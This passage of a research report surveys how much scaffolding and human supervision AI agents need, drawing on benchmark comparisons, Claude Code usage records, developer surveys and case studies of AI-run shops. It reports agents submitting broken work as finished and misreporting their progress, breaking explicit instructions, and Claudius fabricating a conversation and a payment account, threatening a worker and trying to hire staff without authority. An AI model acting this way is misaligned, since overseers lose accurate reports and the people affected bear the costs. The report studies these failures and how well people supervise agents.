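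The single session also did well against four published systems that use elaborate software. With the model GLM 5.2, it earned medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the four did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that guidance mainly helps weaker models. The single session still included a little guidance, because its software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped before time was up.

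### Plain loops and commercial products

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding products that the companies have put a great deal of work into, beat simple research scaffolds. It used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR had already run Opus in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and GPT-5 in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts and encourage to-do lists.

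When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code gave Opus a longer time horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Planning hurt Opus in one Claude Code run, where it made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also noted that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, so their advantages may not appear when the products run unattended.

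Small differences between scaffolds may be noise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added a control that earlier comparisons lacked by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

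The choice of scaffold did change the scores of some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not resume answers that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested in all three scaffolds, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

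The minimal scaffold also did well on larger jobs. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) used 53 tasks from software that runs AI models for users. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 75.5% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, compared with 69.8% for Opus in Claude Code and 73.6% for Sol in Codex.

### Older and newer models

Guidance from the software around a model used to matter more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved 23.2% of the tasks with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, and 38.8% with Agentless, which has it follow a fixed sequence.

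Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared leaderboard scores for successive Claude models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold. Adding the scores for Opus 4.5 from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives three generations:

| Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain from OpenHands | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 points | 29% |
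| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 points | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 0.8 points | 3% |

A model that already solves most tasks has less room to gain, so the last column is the better test, and its values also fall. Both scaffolds provide a command line, so most of the difference comes from guidance and refinements to the tools. However, these are leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment. Liu and Han cite a study in which reruns of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points, so the two smaller gains could be noise, though the 13.6-point gain probably isn't.

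Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with ten open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 percentage points (18 tasks) for the weakest to 2.7 (8 tasks) for the strongest. The pattern was less regular among the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the weakest and helped the middle ones more, while the strongest scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent.

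*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar contrast between strong and weak models of about the same age. Its 51 hardest tasks are the most informative, because the stronger models solve nearly all the others. Across three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of the 51, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling, the weakest, solved between 21 and 32. The range can be even wider for small coding models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and colleagues in which one such model's success rate varied by up to 44 points across six scaffolds.

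### Where stronger models gained more

The trend reverses on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent tries out an existing program and writes code from scratch that behaves the same way. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better on this benchmark with OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code.

To find out why, they added components to mini-SWE-agent separately. Better file tools, which are equipment, raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points. A strong model also benefited from guidance: helper agents with task-specific instructions, such as comparing the two programs' outputs and reviewing the result before submission, raised the score by 5.9 points. General-purpose helpers and automatic compression of the agent's history each lowered it.

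Much of the benefit seems to have come from better judgement about how long to explore. On one program, Qwen in the minimal scaffold made 133 trials of the original and then passed 25% of the tests. With all the components added, it made 43 trials and passed 68%. On another program, Qwen in the minimal scaffold started writing after three trials and passed 62% of the tests. With all the components, it made 45 trials and passed 75%. Knowing when one has learned enough to start is the kind of judgement Ruthenis says models lack. But Hu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning and allowed 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and both choices may have made guidance more useful than usual.

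The most direct test of the prediction also went against it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) wrote down in advance that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that make the model plan, one of which also makes it rate its own progress. On the easier questions, once he excluded runs affected by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as models got stronger, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold that adds both planning and self-rating.

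It is hard to know how much of those 28 points came from planning. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the scaffolds differed in tools as well as guidance. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning, and a required planning step may simply have restored some of it. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

These results make sense together if guidance helps most when a task is just beyond what a model can do alone. Weaker models can't use the guidance, and stronger ones don't need it. As models improve, the tasks where guidance helps get harder. Someone who always gives the newest model the hardest job it can almost do would then keep finding that it needs careful handling. This may partly explain why Ruthenis noticed so little change between models.

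The prediction therefore holds for guidance on well-defined tasks with checkable answers, where several independent comparisons show the gain shrinking to almost nothing. It has not held for long, open-ended tasks, although the evidence there is thinner and comes from models with their reasoning turned off. It does not hold for equipment, since frontier models gained a great deal from a command line and Astra gained 37 points from its memory. Equipment can help a more capable model more, as good tools help a skilled carpenter more than a beginner.

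### Scaffolding that models write or absorb

An elaborate scaffold may stop helping because models now write some of the guidance themselves. In another ARC-AGI-3 trial, Astra could run its own code, and for each game it built a set of tools that a developer would once have had to write. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

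Models can also write scaffolding for other models. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold after reading the earlier versions, their scores and records of what had gone wrong. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the resulting scaffold, compared with 58.0% in Claude Code and 74.7% in one of the best scaffolds written by people. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, up from 27.5% in Claude Code. Opus, the stronger model, improved more over its Claude Code score than Haiku did, which is further evidence against the prediction.

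However, Lee and colleagues improved and tested the scaffold on the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used the method in the same way and warns against treating its gains as a fair win over other scaffolds. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an automatically improved scaffold can raise the average score while leaving the agent worse at the harder problems. The method did better in a separate test on mathematics, where a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised scores on new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models.

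Training can also build guidance into the model itself. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that their plain session did so well because developers now train models to plan, run code and fix errors over long sessions, so an outer program that tells them to do so adds little. OpenAI trains its models with the same retained reasoning and summarised histories that it uses in its products. But a model can become too closely fitted to the scaffold it was trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

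A model may not be able to take over all the work of the software around it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to perform every step of a procedure may still be unable to carry out the whole procedure by itself. To do so, it might need to be larger or to reason for longer.

Ruthenis could reply that training only adds to a model's stock of templates. The machine-learning experiments offer some evidence against this, because the agents in the plain session tried relatively rare techniques and changed their approach as the deadline neared. But these models have been trained on problems like those in public competitions, and he would want to see the same behavior on a kind of problem they weren't trained for.

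How much human management a system needs depends more on who has to write its scaffolding than on whether it has any. If a model writes its own tools or has learned the procedure in training, people have less to do on each task. But in all these experiments, people still had to supply the goal and the scoring. Meta-Harness could improve a scaffold only because somebody had already written 89 tasks with automatic tests.

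Outside checks also remain useful for the strongest models. In SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues examined 19 tasks for which they could start the finished system and send it real requests. Of the agents' solutions, 69.4% passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% also worked when the whole system ran. About a third of the solutions that passed the other tests were therefore broken, and the agents had submitted them as finished.

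## Usage records and practitioner surveys: how closely people supervise agents

In the SWE-Serve experiment, agents submitted broken work as finished, and in a real company somebody would have had to catch it. Experiments such as METR's deliberately leave the agent to work alone, so they can't show how much help and checking people provide in practice. Usage records and surveys of the people who run agents can show this, although people may manage agents more or less than the agents need.

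### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The fullest public records come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on complete Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 single actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Claude. The company used the sessions to time each turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the transcripts, so Claude judged how complex a task was, whether it succeeded and whether a person took part.

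The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most requests were small. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

However, running time is a crude measure of independence. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from software companies, puts the same threshold at 94 minutes, but one of the long runs lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish. Another agent only checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

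Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experience may not account for all of these differences, because anyone who reached 750 sessions in the few months of the study was an unusually heavy user and may have differed from other users from the start.

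Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Thane Ruthenis's account of language models does not predict a steady fall in human help, so this is some of the best evidence against it. But the staff were also getting better at using the tool, and Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded.

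People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can test the work and undo most mistakes. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, so people may be slower to reduce their supervision.

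### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The last column below is this report's interpretation, not Anthropic's. It applies the distinction from the Lisbon example between assistance, which a more capable agent would not need, and supervision, which it might still need.

| Reason for the stop | Share | Kind of management |
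|---|---|---|
| *Claude stopped to:* | | |
| offer a choice of approaches | 35% | unclear |
| gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | assistance |
| clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | assistance |
| ask for passwords or other access | 12% | supervision |
| get approval before acting | 11% | supervision |
| *The user interrupted because:* | | |
| Claude needed technical context or correction | 32% | assistance |
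| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | unclear |
| the user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | neither |
| the user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | unclear |
| the requirements had changed | 5% | neither |

If Claude's stops and the interruptions count equally, about 33% of the occasions were assistance and about 12% were supervision. Another 30% or so could be either. For example, when Claude offers two approaches, it may be unable to tell which is better, or it may be leaving a matter of taste to the project's owner. If every unclear case were supervision, supervision would account for 41%, more than assistance. The remaining occasions involved changed plans or reasons that Anthropic did not list.

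The table also seems to omit ordinary permission prompts, because they pause a turn without ending it. Most sessions still had these prompts switched on, and clicking on one is at least formally supervision. People may therefore supervise agents more often than they assist them, even if assisting takes more thought.

A more recent survey also suggests that developers step in mainly to assist. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only about a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command or touch files it should leave alone. But the developers' answers about where agents should pause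 leaned towards supervision, with 65% wanting a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% wanting one when instructions were ambiguous.

### Records from outside Anthropic

People mostly correct agents after they finish rather than by interrupting them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them, about 69% of them in Claude Code. Users interrupted Claude in roughly 4 to 5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. After about 46% of prompts, they let Claude finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. In total, they interrupted or objected on half of their prompts.

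Baumann and colleagues also disagree with Anthropic about whether Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic reported that it does, and that it asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. In SWE-chat, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two studies may count questions differently, and programmers who publish their sessions are not typical. Still, outsiders can inspect the sessions in SWE-chat, so that figure deserves at least as much weight as Anthropic's.

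The agents often succeeded despite all this correction. 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success, and 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what the programmers saved. In an earlier, smaller release of the dataset, programmers kept 44% of the agents' code and objected to 41% of turns. Both shares are higher in the newer release, though the rise in objections is slight. This looks like what Ruthenis predicts, that people will go on correcting models even as the models improve, but the comparison doesn't control for task size. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, so people were asking agents to do more.

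The kind of mistake may be changing too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected. They found 16,118. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by calling it finished too early. Faulty code came to only 18%. (Some cases fell into more than one group.)

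The overall rate of such episodes declined over time, but those in which the agent disobeyed instructions or reported falsely made up a growing share of the remainder. An agent that programs better makes fewer coding errors and needs less help, but if it ignores limits or misreports its work, it still needs supervision. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of resolved episodes required an explicit correction from the user. The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes, so we can infer little from that figure about how the rest ended.

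### Who decides what

People can also manage an agent by deciding what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about carrying out the plan, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four turns.

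Claude did more per prompt for people who knew the task well. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here is specific to the task, so an accountant who can't program may be an expert on a script for checking accounts. Much of the gap exists because the two groups work on different things. When Anthropic compared similar work, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about 9% more actions, or about 41% in total (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

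Novices' sessions reached verified success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users at the intermediate level and above, the rate was 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Ruthenis is therefore right that the user still contributes something the model lacks, but a working knowledge of the subject is enough to supply most of it.

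These figures cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic left out sessions that programs start without a person present, which account for a substantial share of Claude Code's use. Average human steering across all uses is probably lower.

### Agents in company products

Companies that build agents into their own services have generally supervised them much more closely. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026, first published in December 2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or on trial. Of the 60 whose builders reported how many steps the system took before a person stepped in, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five.

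Sixteen of the 20 teams had given their agent a fixed workflow. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works through each part by itself but cannot change the order or the objective. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks before anything reached the real system.

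The teams imposed these limits mainly because they couldn't rely on the agents to behave correctly every time. Many also had no quick way to tell when an agent had made a mistake. If an AI agent makes an error in insurance work, for example, people may not notice until a claim fails or a patient's approval is late. Some agents could therefore only read data and suggest actions, which an engineer then carried out. Of the 31 systems whose builders described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output.

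A fixed workflow, like the date template in the Lisbon example, is assistance that engineers supply in advance. A person who approves each recommendation provides both assistance and supervision, and better models would mainly reduce the need for assistance. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so ten steps was a cautious choice for the models of 2025. It is weak evidence of what agents could handle in late 2026.

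### Work before and after the run

Session logs miss much of the management that happens outside the session. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

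The developers rarely watched the agent work. They agreed a plan with it and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote standing instructions or lists of forbidden actions, but the group relied mainly on prompts, and some kept the default settings. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to give up control completely, because the agent would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one. Another found it easier, when a run went wrong, to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again than to redirect it. A log would record at most one interruption, even if the developer had spent an hour preparing.

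Reviewing took the most effort. The developers understood the code less well because they had not written it, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimming the agent's summary. They also trusted the agent more on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to judge it. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

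Wu and colleagues found the same pattern a year later. Of their respondents, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The hardest activities were understanding code that respondents had not written and keeping track of changes. Some respondents (38%) said they chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

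### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its records that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them. If so, people supervise the models more than necessary, and counts of approvals make the models look less capable than they are.

One of Anthropic's arguments is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If ability alone decided how long Claude worked, their length should have jumped with each new model, so the smooth rise suggests that people were gradually using independence that was already available. However, Jellyfish Research found a jump when Claude Opus 4.7 came out. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose above 150 minutes as people tried the model, then settled at about 90 minutes, inside the range for the previous model. Users apparently test a new model's limits and then return to what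 suits their work, which could happen whether or not models can handle more independence than people usually give them.

Anthropic also notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. It warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long tasks take people. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been at the model's limit. The model also fails half the tasks at that limit, which is a good reason not to leave it unsupervised on many of them.

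Differences between people who have access to the same tools are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If people gave agents as much independence as the work allowed, the kind of work should matter more. The rest of the variation is unexplained, and some developers have better reasons for caution than others, so not all of the difference between developers is due to unnecessary supervision.

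OpenAI's records for Codex show an even larger contrast. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with access to both Codex and ChatGPT. Over four weeks, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% in outside organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. The three groups had access to much the same technology, so its capability can't explain the whole difference. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that circumstances hold firms back over Dwarkesh Patel's view that the models can't do the job. But OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and work that suits the tool, and most people with a personal ChatGPT account have no software to write.

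The overhang, whatever its size, may be shrinking because people are delegating larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of skilled human work had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), it had reached 25.6%. More than 10% of all users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which is too many for one person to watch closely. However, a model estimated the hours, and requesting a day's work doesn't mean it was done well. The Next Web points out that the study has no data on whether quality improved, and that time spent checking may use up the time saved by faster work.

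Ordinary usage records only show how much supervision people chose to give. To measure how much agents need, a company would have to remove some supervision and compare the results. READY does something close to this when it tests which hospital audits can go through without review.

### Whether people can still supervise

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that using agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. This challenges the overhang argument's assumption that supervision works and that there is merely too much of it. Users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing harm, and agents produce text faster than users can read it. After enough prompts, users stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. In the longer run, they get less practice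 at the work itself and become worse at spotting errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's failure as the machine does more.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, and some comes from interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. The paper makes a good case that skills could decline, but it does not measure any decline among people who supervise agents.

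The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people approve agents' actions without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more independence did not make up for it with closer checks or more safeguards. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much they used agents.

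Approving some actions without close review is sensible, since many are harmless. The developers did this most with internet access and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. They did it least with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved those without close review. Reading a password file leaves no trace in the finished code, so even a careful reviewer could not find it there later.

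People who check an agent's work often miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The person and the agent together got this wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant ordering side dishes with a pizza read in the agent's log that three items were in the basket and believed it, although there were only two.

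The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These are small studies of people new to the system, but they show why a record of human approval is poor evidence that anyone checked the work.

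A person can therefore supervise an agent too much and too little in the same session. The woman in Leeds might click "approve" on forty harmless web pages and then, out of habit, on a hotel room for a night she will spend on the plane. A log would show 41 approvals, of which forty were unnecessary and one failed to catch a mistake. The total doesn't measure how much supervision the agent needed, or even set an upper limit on it.

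Anthropic's recommendations partly overlap with those of Mitchell and colleagues, although their worries are opposite. Anthropic advises against rules that make a person approve every action, and wants people to be able to see what an agent is doing and step in when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues want deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of supervisors, and training to recognise fatigue. Developers seem to want something simpler. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more independence, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo what an agent had done. Being able to undo an agent's actions would let people leave it alone for longer, even though the agent would be no more capable.

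## Case reports: agents given a shop or a research project to run

Usage records show how often people step in, but a detailed account of one agent's work can show what those people had to do and why. The most detailed accounts are of agents that companies put in charge of a small business and told to make a profit. People had to keep rescuing these businesses from the agents' bad decisions. Models seem to need much less help with a research problem if a program can check the answer.

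### A small shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set the goal of making a profit and avoiding bankruptcy. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

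Claudius's decisions are a better guide to how much management it needed than restocking, which a human manager might also leave to somebody else. It found suppliers of unusual goods quickly and refused requests for dangerous ones. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to bear the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

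Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is more telling than the cubes because Claudius had accepted the right advice, and a human manager would have considered the matter closed.

Customers and Andon Labs' staff discovered many of the mistakes. On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a story that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

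### Tools, checklists and a chief executive

Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of scaffolding and added some in a second phase, described in its report *Project Vend* (2025). The company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare prices in a browser and collect payment before ordering.

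The business did much better. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and Claudius opened branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to look up the price and the delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but the quotes were more realistic. A second agent, which handled T-shirts and other custom merchandise, also worked well, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

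A third agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was less useful. Cash was supposed to set targets and enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which lost the shop the item's full price. It refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights Cash and Claudius messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that the two ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

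People still had to supervise the agents and help them. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for things, so a person saw every purchase before it went through. The help mostly consisted of rescuing the agents from mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anybody and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

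Many of these customers were trying to trick the agent, and Anthropic encouraged them because it wanted to find weaknesses. It later handed a machine to Wall Street Journal reporters, who talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. An ordinary office would have produced fewer emergencies, although any real shop has some dishonest customers.

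According to Andon Labs, the best models could run the vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025 (summarised in technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because Anthropic had changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its staff had grown tired of haggling. The cause matters for Thane Ruthenis's argument about language models, because a checklist is still human help. If the newer model would have checked its prices without the checklist, then it did need less help.

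### A shop with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease, provided $100,000 and told Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, to make a profit. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Luna controls the bank account, orders, prices, hiring, rosters and the staff's daily tasks, with the help of subordinate agents. It can also watch the shop through cameras, and customers talk to it through a telephone receiver on the counter.

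Luna found painters on Yelp, advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in the first two weeks that Luna also made mistakes with the rosters and placed large orders the shop did not need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

A widely repeated figure for the shop's loss is wrong. Huxiu reported that the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, but Schäfer, citing Der Spiegel, says just under $62,000 was the amount left, so the loss was about $38,000. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter from the local news site SFGate saw a similar balance of $60,000 on the shop's own screens.

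Luna had sold about 800 products for around $25,000, but the AI cost about $26,000, so the shop would have lost money even if its rent, wages and stock had been free. At about $6,500 a month, Luna was not obviously cheaper than a human manager. Still, many new shops lose money in their first months, and this one has a high rent. The work the employees had to do is better evidence about management than the shop's balance.

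Luna's original plan was to have no price tags, so that customers would have to telephone it for prices. The employees ignored this and put up tags, though Luna still chose the prices. One employee, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna sends him to the back room, he sometimes stays on the shop floor because nobody else would be watching it. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a dropped coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off. Huxiu, however, says that Luna granted leave too freely and fell behind on the rent.

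Andon Labs' descriptions of Luna's independence are not quite consistent. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that there were no human "decision-makers", and told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Moneywise repeats the second remark but adds that Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consulted "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. SFGate's reporter thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision.

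"Every" is hard to believe if there are dozens a day. The other statements are compatible if people approve only the expensive decisions. However, an agent can't reliably report how much help it gets. Luna could count the questions it sent to the Board, but it might never learn that Carson had ignored an instruction because it made no sense.

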